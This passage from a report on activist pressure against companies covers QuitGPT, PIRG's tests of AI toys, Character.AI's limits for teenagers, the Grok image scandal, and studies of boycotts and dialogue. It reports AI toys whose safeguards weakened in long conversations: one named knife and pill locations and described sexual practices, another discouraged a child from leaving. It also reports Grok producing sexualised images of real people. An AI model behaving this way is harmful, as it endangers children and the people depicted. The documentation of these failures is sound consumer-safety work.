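Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

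The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future toxic, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Lovely (2026) credited OpenAI staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which drew on internal Slack messages.

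Brockman's explanation supports Lovely, because the distraction he mentioned was to "people here". The timing also fits, since he wrote within weeks of the May meeting. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, but they gave after his message, so their donations cannot have caused it. The best evidence for QuitGPT's influence is that the second donation was already late by the end of March, before the May meeting but after the boycott's busiest month. But staff were also uneasy about the donations in February, so the boycott may not have caused even the delay. The boycott could also have influenced the decision through the staff, who had to read about it and answer their friends' questions.

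Brockman gave QuitGPT only part of what it wanted. He made no promise about the future, like the music festivals that said they had no current plans to scan faces. His message concerned Leading the Future, not Trump's MAGA Inc. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was still spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

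By the time of the Psst.org interview, QuitGPT had added a demand that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The organisers said they would continue until someone had verified that OpenAI had met their demands. They were still campaigning in June, after reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

### Where the boycotters went

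QuitGPT recommended Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and a few smaller services that promise more privacy, such as Confer and Lumo. It advised against Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. It based its recommendations mainly on politics and privacy, not on how safely the companies develop AI. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report less than a year earlier. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Google a C and Anthropic a C+.

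People who switched did not necessarily get away from military AI either. Google kept its Pentagon contract, and Platformer notes that the American military was using Claude in operations in Iran. Anthropic had also recently entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them, a narrower objection than many protesters had.

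In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a boycott of every company's chatbots and other generative AI tools. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading developers are, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without the public's consent. His boycott would not reward one developer for another's misconduct, but participants would have to give up much more. Most of the protesters Platformer interviewed outside OpenAI in March used AI regularly, many of them daily. They could give up ChatGPT easily because they had another chatbot to use.

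## Toys, chatbots and app stores: pressing companies that sell or carry AI products

Because many people use AI through products that other companies make or sell, campaigners can press the toy maker, the chatbot service, the shop or the app store, as well as the developer behind the model. In November 2025 a consumer group tested a talking teddy bear, and its maker withdrew it within about a week. Campaigners took much longer to get teenagers off companion chatbots. In January 2026 campaigners asked Apple and Google to drop X and its chatbot, Grok, from their app stores, but the companies removed neither app.

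### Four toys for $494

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots for $494 in total. One was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. The others were a talking rocket from Curio, a robot called Miko 3 and a smaller robot that couldn't stay online long enough to be tested.

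The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They tried both short exchanges and longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. They set the user's age to five on the rocket and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly dodged questions about sex and drugs. But Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and in longer conversations it described sexual practices in detail. It also brought up role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without being asked. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. Miko 3 sometimes discouraged users from leaving. When a researcher said she wanted to play with her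 friends, it started a nursery rhyme video.

The testers were adults who questioned the toys persistently, and Murray and colleagues admit that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also gave different answers at different times, and the researchers did not measure how often each one failed. The tests therefore show that Kumma could fail badly, but not how likely it was to do so with a four-year-old. That possibility was enough to embarrass FoloToy, since few parents would accept even a small chance of such a failure.

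### How the complaint reached OpenAI

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI what it thought of companies putting its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues wondered why OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT but let other companies put its models in toys for younger children.

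The report came out on 13 November. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, although OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) dates the suspension to early the following week. OpenAI said its policies prohibit any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors (Bacon, *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, 2025). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

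Here the supplier, OpenAI, punished the buyer, whereas in the old-growth timber campaign the buyers put pressure on their supplier. PIRG had recordings of a customer's product breaking a rule OpenAI already had, so it did not have to persuade OpenAI to adopt a new one. In the decision rule given earlier, OpenAI's cost of complying (C) was probably tiny, since it only had to cut off one small toy company. Defending the bear would have done OpenAI much more harm, because the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, was already suing it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered it and six other companies to report on how their chatbots affect children.

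Campaigners can use this method only if they know which developer supplies the product. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in the small print of its privacy policy, and Miko did not make clear which model its robot used. A toy maker that loses one supplier can also switch to another. Kumma's owners could already choose Mistral's model, which OpenAI's suspension did not affect.

### What changed in the bear

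By 25 November FoloToy was selling its toys again, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that Kumma was on the company's website at the old price of $99.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access to its models. Landymore based the headline of *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* on the menu where owners choose a model, which now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered his questions. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used Coze, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be right, because the bear could use Coze by default and still offer GPT-5.1 on the menu.

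FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system, but these descriptions are too vague for outsiders to check. PIRG's retests are better evidence. In December 2025 Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. In November 2026 PIRG still rated the bear as improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. If so, the newer model deserves more credit than FoloToy's audit.

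Miko 3 improved too, and there is no report of any developer cutting off its maker. By late 2026 it had stopped discouraging users from leaving, and parents could switch off its chatbot while keeping its games and stories, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Miko may have cared more about bad publicity than FoloToy did because big shops such as Walmart and Target sold its robot, while FoloToy sold Kumma from its own website.

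But other toys had the same problems. PIRG tested seven for its 2026 report. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny both became sexually explicit in long conversations, the bunny for the second year running. The bunny's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes, and the panda's after 30 to 40. Restarting the panda did not restore its safeguards because it retained earlier conversations, so a small child could continue a conversation that an older brother had started.

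More than 1,500 companies in China make AI toys. If PIRG tested seven toys a year, it would need more than 200 years to test one from each company. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, wants AI developers to vet the companies that put their models in toys. Vetting would catch more of the bad toys before children use them, but it would cost developers much more than suspending a customer after a scandal.

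### Mattel's missing toy

In June 2025 Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Mattel planned to announce a first product towards the end of the year. The company had already withdrawn Hello Barbie, a talking doll launched in 2015, after a backlash over privacy and hacking.

That November the children's advocacy group Fairplay advised parents not to buy AI toys at all. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), which dozens of organisations endorsed, gives five reasons:

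- the toys usually run on the same AI as chatbots that have already harmed children;
- they exploit young children's trust;
- they may disrupt children's relationships and resilience;
- they collect intimate data about families;
- they displace creative play.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Anyone can check that a toy has a microphone or a camera, but Fairplay acknowledges that nobody yet knows what happens to a child who deeply trusts an AI toy. Fairplay infers the harm from research on child development. PIRG was more open to possible benefits, and cited a study in which a chatbot helped primary school pupils learn English.

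The two groups also wanted different things. A toy maker could meet many of PIRG's complaints with better safeguards, but no safeguard would satisfy Fairplay. FoloToy would have had to abandon its business to meet Fairplay's demand. Mattel had much less to lose by meeting it, because it had no AI toy on sale and plenty of other toys to sell.

On 15 December Mattel confirmed that it would not release an OpenAI product that year. Common Dreams reported that the eventual product would be for older teenagers. Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) thanked Mattel for listening to "our coalition of experts and advocates" and urged it to make the delay permanent.

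Fairplay may have helped, but Mattel did not say so, and the product may not have been ready. The Kumma scandal also gave Mattel an example of what could happen to its own brand, and OpenAI's age rule was a reason to avoid young children regardless of what campaigners said. It is hard to know what Mattel gave up, as with the music festivals that had no plans to scan faces.

In January 2026 Fairplay and PIRG led a letter to Mattel, FoloToy and four other toy makers, signed by 67 organisations and 42 individuals. According to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), the signatories wanted the companies to publish their answers to two senators' questions about safeguards. Later that month Steve Padilla, a Californian state senator, asked Mattel and OpenAI what ages their products were for and whether any would act as a child's friend. His letter,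 published by the California State Senate (2026), also describes his bill to stop the sale of toys with AI chatbots for four years.

*Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), on the toy blog toynews-online.biz, reported in November that California would pause sales of AI toys for under-16s from 1 January. In December, advocates urged other states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). A ban would also cover companies whose toys PIRG does not test.

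### Character.AI and the under-18s

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories.

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* rated social AI companions "Unacceptable" for minors, and the group supported bills in California and New York to protect them. But a bad rating does a company little harm if teenagers ignore it, as many would.

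Bereaved families could put much more pressure on companies by suing them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Other families also sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The company then faced a possible trial in which lawyers would read Sewell's conversations to a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

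Regulators and politicians probably had the most influence on the timing of Character.AI's change. The FTC questioned the company and six others in September 2025. The day before Character.AI announced the change, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company is unlikely to have redesigned its service overnight because of the bill, but it had known about the FTC's questions for weeks. In its announcement, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

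The lawsuits were probably the most important cause, because they attached named victims and possible damages to a general worry about teenagers. They also gave politicians a reason to act. The groups overlapped, though, as the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Garcia, also endorsed Fairplay's advice on toys.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat with teenagers was a bigger concession than replacing the model in a teddy bear, although the company said under-18s were less than a tenth of its users. The limit depends on how well the company can tell a 15-year-old from an adult, and teenagers have a reason to lie about their age.

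### The joint ballot measure

Common Sense Media had joined the Facebook advertising boycott in 2020, but with OpenAI it turned to a ballot measure. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Common Sense Media then proposed a measure that would let the state's voters set strict rules for children's AI. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December, and on 9 January 2026 the two announced that they had merged their proposals.

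The joint measure would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to support it. Each side avoided an expensive fight in which voters might have rejected both competing measures or passed the other side's.

Critics complained that OpenAI was helping to write the rules it would have to follow, and that families would get no new right to sue. The second complaint matters more, given the effect lawsuits had just had on Character.AI. State officials can enforce a law against OpenAI but may be too busy or reluctant to do so, and a right to sue would let bereaved parents go to court without relying on them.

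Common Sense Media could reply that an audit required by law is worth more than another critical report. It had also started with a real threat, since a ballot measure can bind a company that refuses to negotiate. But the agreement only proposed a law. It also made Common Sense Media a partner of a company it rates, and the two had worked together on guidance for families since 2024. Parents might reasonably wonder whether the group would be as hard on OpenAI as on its competitors.

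### Asking Apple and Google to remove X

Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Twenty-eight advocacy groups, including the women's group UltraViolet, asked Apple and Google on 14 January to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. They argued that the apps broke the stores' own rules, the same argument that had worked on OpenAI over Kumma. Three Democratic senators had made a similar request the previous week.

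Both apps stayed in both stores, but Apple and Google may still have pressured X through private warnings, which outsiders would not see.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which angered critics who thought it was charging for abuse. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The groups' letter came the same day, so it is unlikely to have caused this change. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok the weekend before, and Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another on the 14th, and the European Commission followed on the 26th. Reporters still managed to get sexualised images out of Grok after the restrictions.

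Shops were much more willing to remove AI toys. After PIRG shared its findings in November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down their online listings for the panda and the bunny. *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that Amazon told Denver7 it had "removed some products to review claims". The toys may therefore come back.

| Target | What it did | How quickly | Likely cost to the target | How well it lasted |
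|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, over Kumma | Suspended FoloToy | Within about a week | Very small | Unclear; the suspension may have ended within a fortnight |
| FoloToy | Withdrew its toys, then changed them | About a week to withdraw them, another to return | Small, apart from lost sales | PIRG still found Kumma improved a year later |
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | A year after Garcia sued | Moderate | Depends on its age checks |
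| Apple and Google, over X and Grok | Removed neither app | – | Large if they had agreed | – |
| Amazon, Walmart and Macy's, over two toys | Removed the listings | Soon after PIRG shared its findings | Very small | Amazon called it a review |

Apple and Google had similar rules to enforce, and the harm in Grok's case was worse because it had real victims, whereas PIRG's findings came from its researchers' own conversations with the toys. The outcomes most likely differed because of the size of the company involved. Hardly anyone would notice if a shop stopped selling the GoLabs AI Panda. Removing X would have cut off new users of a major social network and started a fight with Musk, who has lawyers, a huge audience and political allies in Washington.

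## Confrontation or collaboration: what studies of many campaigns found

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a company gave in because of the campaign, and harder to tell whether friendly talks would have done as well. Several research teams have therefore compared hundreds or thousands of cases. In their data, boycotts and private talks each succeed about one time in five. These similar rates do not show which works better, because campaigners tend to use the two tactics on different companies.

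### Who protests and who files lawsuits

*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) studies which groups use which tactics. Its data cover environmental disputes at 331 large American companies since 1971, according to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*. Traditional campaign groups relied on protests and boycotts. Religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder proposals, which ask a company's owners to vote on a change at the annual meeting.

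Protests and boycotts were associated with more press coverage, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors seeing the company as riskier. These associations may not be causal, since some of the coverage may have come first and attracted the protesters. Still, a group that wants to worry lenders and shareholders may do better with a lawsuit than with a protest.

Companies that spent heavily on research faced fewer protests and boycotts but more lawsuits. Companies with plenty of cash attracted protests but comparatively few lawsuits, probably because activists did not expect to outlast them in court.

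Baron's theory, described earlier, is that a company that gives in easily attracts more activists. Eesley and colleagues found this only for protests and boycotts. Companies that had conceded something to investors later faced fewer contested shareholder votes, presumably because those investors thought the company was listening.

### What boycotts leave behind

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They searched the press for boycotts and found 210, of which 22.4 per cent ended in a concession. King had earlier found 25 per cent in a separate sample. Both figures leave out boycotts that no newspaper reported, and those probably failed more often.

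Companies that activists attack repeatedly often set up a board committee on social responsibility or start publishing an annual report on it. McDonnell and colleagues wanted to know whether these mostly defensive steps later made a company easier to influence.

They measured this by how the company treated shareholder proposals on social issues. It could concede, in which case the shareholders withdrew the proposal. It could let the proposal go to a vote. Or it could fight, by asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. If P is the number of proposals conceded, N the number fought and V the total, the company's score for the year is:

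- (P² − PN) ÷ V² if it conceded more than it fought;
- (PN − N²) ÷ V² if it fought more than it conceded;
- zero if the two are equal.

The score runs from −1 for a company that fights every proposal to 1 for a company that concedes every proposal. A company that receives four proposals, concedes two, fights one and lets one go to a vote scores (4 − 2) ÷ 16, or 0.125.

Companies that were attacked more were more likely to set up a committee or issue a report. For each of 121 such steps, McDonnell and colleagues compared the company with a similar one that did not take the same step that year. The companies that took the step became more receptive than their matches, and the difference remained four years later, partly because the matched companies became less receptive.

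Nike is the study's main example. It resisted campaigners over sweatshops for years, including during protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it. In 2001 it set up a board committee and published its first report. By the time of the study, it had conceded all but two of the social proposals it had received in 20 years.

This is decent evidence that a failed boycott can still help the next group. But matching only accounts for differences the researchers could measure, and a new chief executive, for example, might both set up a committee and be friendlier to activists. It is also unclear whether the companies behaved any better. Their social responsibility ratings did not rise after they adopted a committee or report. McDonnell and colleagues use this to rule out the possibility that the adopters were simply becoming more responsible. It also means that a company can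 agree to more proposals without improving on the measures raters use.

### Small effects on share prices

In *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms’ Stock Performance*, Sinha (2019) tested whether campaigns cost shareholders money. The data cover 405 listed American companies from 2010 to 2015 and contain 7,729 campaign events, where an event is one company targeted on one day. Sinha used 250 trading days of earlier prices to estimate how each share normally moved with the market. Sinha then used this estimate to calculate the expected return from five days before the event to five days after, and subtracted it from the actual return.

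On average, shares fell by 0.09 per cent more than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. Environmental campaigns had a clearer effect, a fall of 0.26 per cent, and campaigns on other issues had no measurable effect. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.26 per cent fall is $260 million, but share prices often move by a larger percentage in an ordinary day.

The average includes a few events in which the groups praised the company. Shares in companies that campaigners had targeted 60 times or fewer fell by about 0.2 per cent, perhaps because investors learned more from an attack on a company that seldom faced one. The earlier studies Sinha cites differed more widely. Capelle-Blancard and Petit found that NGO disclosures had no effect on the share prices of 100 large companies, while Couttenier and Hatte found a fall of about 2 per cent for companies sponsoring events such as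 the Olympics.

Sinha found that share prices fell less at companies that sell mostly to the public, and suggests that investors may expect such companies to change their behaviour. If so, shares might barely move at a company that is about to give in but drop at one that is preparing to resist for a long time, which would make share prices a poor guide to whether a campaign is succeeding.

*The Value of NGO Activism* examines a narrower kind of attack, in which NGOs accuse a company of making misleading environmental or social claims. Share prices fell after these accusations too, especially when the issue mattered to the company's finances. Companies accused over their climate claims later cut their direct emissions, such as those from their own factories and vehicles, while emissions in their supply chains rose.

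The same thing could happen after any campaign whose demand covers only a company's own operations, as Greenpeace's demands on Facebook's electricity did, because the company can meet the demand by outsourcing the polluting work. The suppliers' emissions may have risen for other reasons, so the timing alone does not prove that these companies did this. But a campaign that counted only the cuts in the companies' own emissions would have overstated what it had achieved.

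The study attributes at least part of the companies' response to large investors, who pressed the companies after the NGOs made their accusations. In these cases the NGOs' confrontation led to dialogue between investors and companies, so it is difficult to credit either the NGOs or the investors alone.

### Campaigning before the votes are in

Shareholders can press a company too, so it matters whether a campaign reaches them before they vote. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) analysed 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 companies in the United States. NGOs were five to six times more likely to campaign in the week of a company's annual meeting than in other weeks. The press pays most attention then, but it is a bad time to try to change votes because most shareholders vote in advance. For example, shareholders had voted more than 85 per cent of the eligible shares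 before Microsoft's 2023 meeting.

Fioretti and colleagues matched the campaigns with shareholder proposals on the same subject at the same company. They counted a proposal as successful if it passed or if the shareholders withdrew it, which they usually do after the company has promised something. Compared with campaigns seven to eleven months before the meeting:

- a campaign one month before raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points;
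- a campaign six months before raised it by about 2 points;
- a campaign in the month of the meeting had no clear effect.

The campaigns six months ahead seem to have worked by encouraging settlements, since they did not raise support for proposals that reached a vote. Campaigns one or three months ahead raised support by nearly 2 percentage points. Average support was only 24 per cent, so most of these proposals still lost by a wide margin.

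When an experienced NGO campaigned three to six months before the meeting, companies' environmental and social ratings also rose by about 2 per cent in the year after the campaign. Campaigns on the day of the meeting had no effect on companies' sales, so most customers seem to have kept buying.

Why, then, do so many groups turn up on the day? Fioretti and colleagues explain it with a model in which an NGO chooses between publicity and influence. Suppose that a campaign on the day brings publicity worth α to the group, and an earlier one brings only a fraction v of that. An earlier campaign can also influence the vote, which is worth G to the group, but only if shareholders take the group seriously. Let π be the chance they give to its being a serious group. Leaving aside later years, the earlier campaign is the better choice when:

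πG > α(1 − v)

In an example with invented numbers, full publicity is worth 10 to a group and influence is worth 20. An early campaign gets only 40 per cent of the publicity, so the group loses 6 by campaigning early. It should still do so if shareholders think the group is at least 30 per cent likely to be serious. In the full model, a group can also build its reputation by succeeding early, which makes the next early campaign more attractive.

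The data fit this fairly well. When inexperienced groups campaigned on the day of the meeting, negative news about the company rose sharply. Younger groups also received more donations after such campaigns, while older groups gained little. Donors may therefore be rewarding young groups for campaigns that change nothing at the company that year, although the publicity could make the groups more effective later.

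NGOs might simply have chosen easier fights when they campaigned early. To check, Fioretti and colleagues used the Fashion Transparency Index, a scorecard of clothing brands. Between 2016 and 2019, its publishers released it on or just before the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh, regardless of when companies held their meetings. Related proposals were 7 percentage points more likely to succeed if the index came out before the meeting. The test is clever, but it covers only 40 proposals at 23 companies, so a few different results would have erased the difference.

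In a later summary, Fioretti and colleagues add that campaigns had less effect at companies with a dominant shareholder, who can ignore everybody else, and at companies where ownership was too scattered for anyone to organise the shareholders.

### Private talks between an investor and 613 companies

Private talks are much harder to study because they usually leave no public record. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012), in *Active Ownership*, avoided this problem by obtaining the internal files of one large investment manager. Between 1999 and 2009, the firm approached 613 American companies 2,152 times about environmental, social or governance issues, through letters, emails, phone calls and meetings with senior managers.

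The success rate was 18 per cent. Success usually took two or three approaches and, on average, a year and a half. Companies that were more worried about their reputations were more likely to agree, even though the investor approached them privately. In the year after a first approach, shares in the companies that eventually agreed rose by 4.4 per cent more than expected, while shares in the others showed no unusual change. The changes may have been good for business, or companies whose prospects were improving may have found it easier to agree.

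The investor is an imperfect stand-in for an NGO because it owned shares in these companies and could vote against the managers or sell. Few charities have that much leverage when they write to a company. The investor also kept the record of its own successes.

One case in the files shows how private and public pressure can overlap. The investor approached a well-known technology company three times about the environment, and the company then adopted a plan to take back and recycle its products. The case is a success for private dialogue in the data, but Dimson and colleagues searched the news and found that Greenpeace had publicly demanded greener behaviour from the company before the investor's first approach.

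### Why the success rates do not settle the question

The success rates of 22 per cent for boycotts and 18 per cent for private talks do not show that boycotts work better. The two tactics involved different demands from different kinds of organisation, and the researchers defined success differently. Even comparable figures would be misleading because of selection bias, which arises when the companies that face one tactic already differ from those that face another.

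Thomas Lyon, an economist at the University of Michigan, writes in the magazine Resources that some NGOs issue demands and boycott companies that resist, while others form partnerships with companies that have shown an interest in improving. McDonnell and colleagues likewise found that the companies most hostile to shareholder proposals faced the most boycotts, though those companies were also larger and more often in the news, which may explain part of the difference. Because confrontational campaigns take on the more resistant companies, they will look less effective than they are.

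Suppose that a group writes to 100 companies and 60 agree after a conversation. The group then campaigns against the other 40, and ten give in. Dialogue has a success rate of 60 per cent and confrontation 25 per cent. But dialogue had already failed with those ten companies, so a group that gave up campaigning because of these figures would lose all ten agreements.

It might also lose some of the 60. If half of them agreed only because they had watched the group attack somebody else, the threat of confrontation produced 40 of the 70 promises, though only ten would be recorded as its results. The egg campaigns show that this is a realistic worry, since Carrefour settled after hearing what would happen if it refused.

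Missing records add to the problem. Neither side has much reason to announce talks that fail quietly, and a company may present a policy that came out of successful talks as its own idea. Nobody knows how many private approaches NGOs make each year, so nobody can calculate what share succeed.

A group with hundreds of similar targets could run a better test by writing to all of them, mentioning a planned campaign in a random half of the letters, and comparing how many promises each half produced. Even this would probably understate the value of a threat, because a company that received the friendly letter could look up what the group did to the last company that refused. None of the researchers above ran such an experiment, so while they can say with some confidence that campaigns have effects and that timing matters, they don't know what would have happened if the same group had taken a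 friendlier approach to the same company.

### Good cop and bad cop

Many people who study these campaigns think movements need both approaches. Lyon calls groups such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network "bad cops" because they threaten companies with harm. "Good cops" such as the World Wildlife Fund and the Environmental Defense Fund offer companies expertise and public approval. Pressure from bad cops gives a company a reason to welcome good cops.

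In the decision rule given earlier, a bad cop raises the expected damage (pD), which makes a company more willing to make a promise. A good cop lowers the cost of complying (C), which makes the company more likely to keep that promise.

The different kinds of activist rarely plan this together. According to strategy+business, they almost never coordinate but are well aware of one another.

*The influence of NGO-corporate relationship on environmental disclosure* (Crapa, Roma and Bruccoleri, 2024) compared the two approaches in Greenpeace's dealings with 24 fashion companies during its Detox campaign against hazardous chemicals in clothing. Companies in conflict with Greenpeace published better environmental information in the short and medium term. Those with a friendlier relationship published poor information at first. In the long run, both groups ended up at a medium level.

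So conflict seems to have worked faster without achieving more in the end. But the evidence is thin, coming from companies' own documents and three interviews with the Greenpeace official who led the campaign. It also covers what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they discharged into rivers. Crapa and colleagues warn that too much pressure, or a conflict that never ends, can encourage companies to exaggerate their environmental record. A company that expects criticism whatever it does has less reason to really improve.

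A bad cop may also help a good cop by changing how other people see the good cop. The radical flank effect is how a movement's more extreme groups affect the support or concessions its moderate groups get. Haines introduced the idea in 1984, after finding that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States had gained funding when more radical ones appeared. The effect can also be negative if the radicals discredit everybody who shares their cause.

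*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. When the radical group used extreme tactics, the moderate group gained support because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

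Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. By contrast, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. Both results can hold if the radicals lose sympathy and some of it shifts to their moderate allies.

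All three studies measured public opinion. Managers deciding whom to negotiate with may react the same way, and Lyon's account assumes something similar, but these experiments did not test managers.

### What collaborators add, and the risk of capture

The reverse effect, of moderate groups on radical ones, has received less attention. Arnold (2021), in *Of Small Steps and Big Leaps*, interviewed managers at 18 Swiss nonprofits. Eight of the nonprofits mainly confronted companies, six mainly collaborated with them and four did some of both.

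The confrontational groups valued their collaborative colleagues more than one might expect. Campaigns are expensive and the public loses interest, so it helps if somebody keeps working with the company afterwards. People harmed by a company may also need a modest improvement now more than a better one in ten years. Some confrontational groups wanted to collaborate too, but feared that their supporters would see it as selling out.

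Collaborators can also do things that are very difficult from outside. They learn how the company makes decisions and can tell it which changes are practical, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with McDonald's waste. They can also strengthen the company's sustainability staff, who may have been losing the same argument internally for years. Such help is probably the best case for collaboration. A protest can get a company to promise a change, but a company that doesn't know how to make the change will miss its deadline even if it means well.

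The main danger of collaboration is capture, which happens when a group becomes so dependent on a company's money, access or goodwill that it stops criticising the company. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, raised this concern when it lent its name to Green Works, a line of Clorox cleaning products, and received 5 per cent of the revenue. The deal drew widespread criticism. Even if the products were cleaner, the Sierra Club had a financial interest in people buying more of them.

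A company can capture an NGO without giving it money. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that activists who work closely with a company's social responsibility committee may moderate their demands over time, although the researchers did not test this. A collaborating NGO's effect on the chance of exposure (q in the decision rule) is therefore uncertain. The NGO is well placed to notice a broken promise, but it may lose its access if it tells anyone.

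Arnold's interviewees had two main complaints about collaboration. First, collaborators endorse weak voluntary standards, so companies can pick the least demanding one and the stronger standards lose members. Second, companies use a partnership as a shield, pointing to one good project when somebody criticises the rest of the business. The confrontational groups felt the harm most when a former ally became a collaborator. That makes sense, because the movement loses a critic and the company gains an endorsement the public is more likely to believe.

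These groups had reasons to think badly of voluntary schemes. At least 14 of the 18 organisations belonged to an alliance that wanted a law to make Swiss companies check their operations and suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental harm, and every successful voluntary scheme weakens the case for such a law. The interviews are good evidence of how campaigners see the problem, but they can't show how often collaboration blocked a stronger rule.

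Confrontational groups in Switzerland did not think that collaborators were taking their donors, a common fear that turned out to be unfounded there. Several regarded their independence from companies as a selling point. Private donations to all three kinds of group grew at similar rates between 2015 and 2019.

Groups can reduce the risk of capture without giving up collaboration. The four Swiss organisations that combined confrontation with collaboration would accept company money only under fairly strict rules, and they still published critical reports. Greenpeace kept grading Facebook publicly after the two became partners, so outsiders could judge whether Greenpeace was being lenient. Outsiders can't judge this when a group takes a company's money and agrees to keep its criticism private.

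## How vulnerable AI developers and their customers are

A company's vulnerability is how much it stands to lose from a pressure campaign, given who pays it, who works for it and how easily they can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic differ a good deal in who pays them. According to the investment firm InterCapital, OpenAI earns most of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic gets about 85 per cent of its revenue from businesses. A threat that worries one company may therefore have little effect on the other.

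### Users

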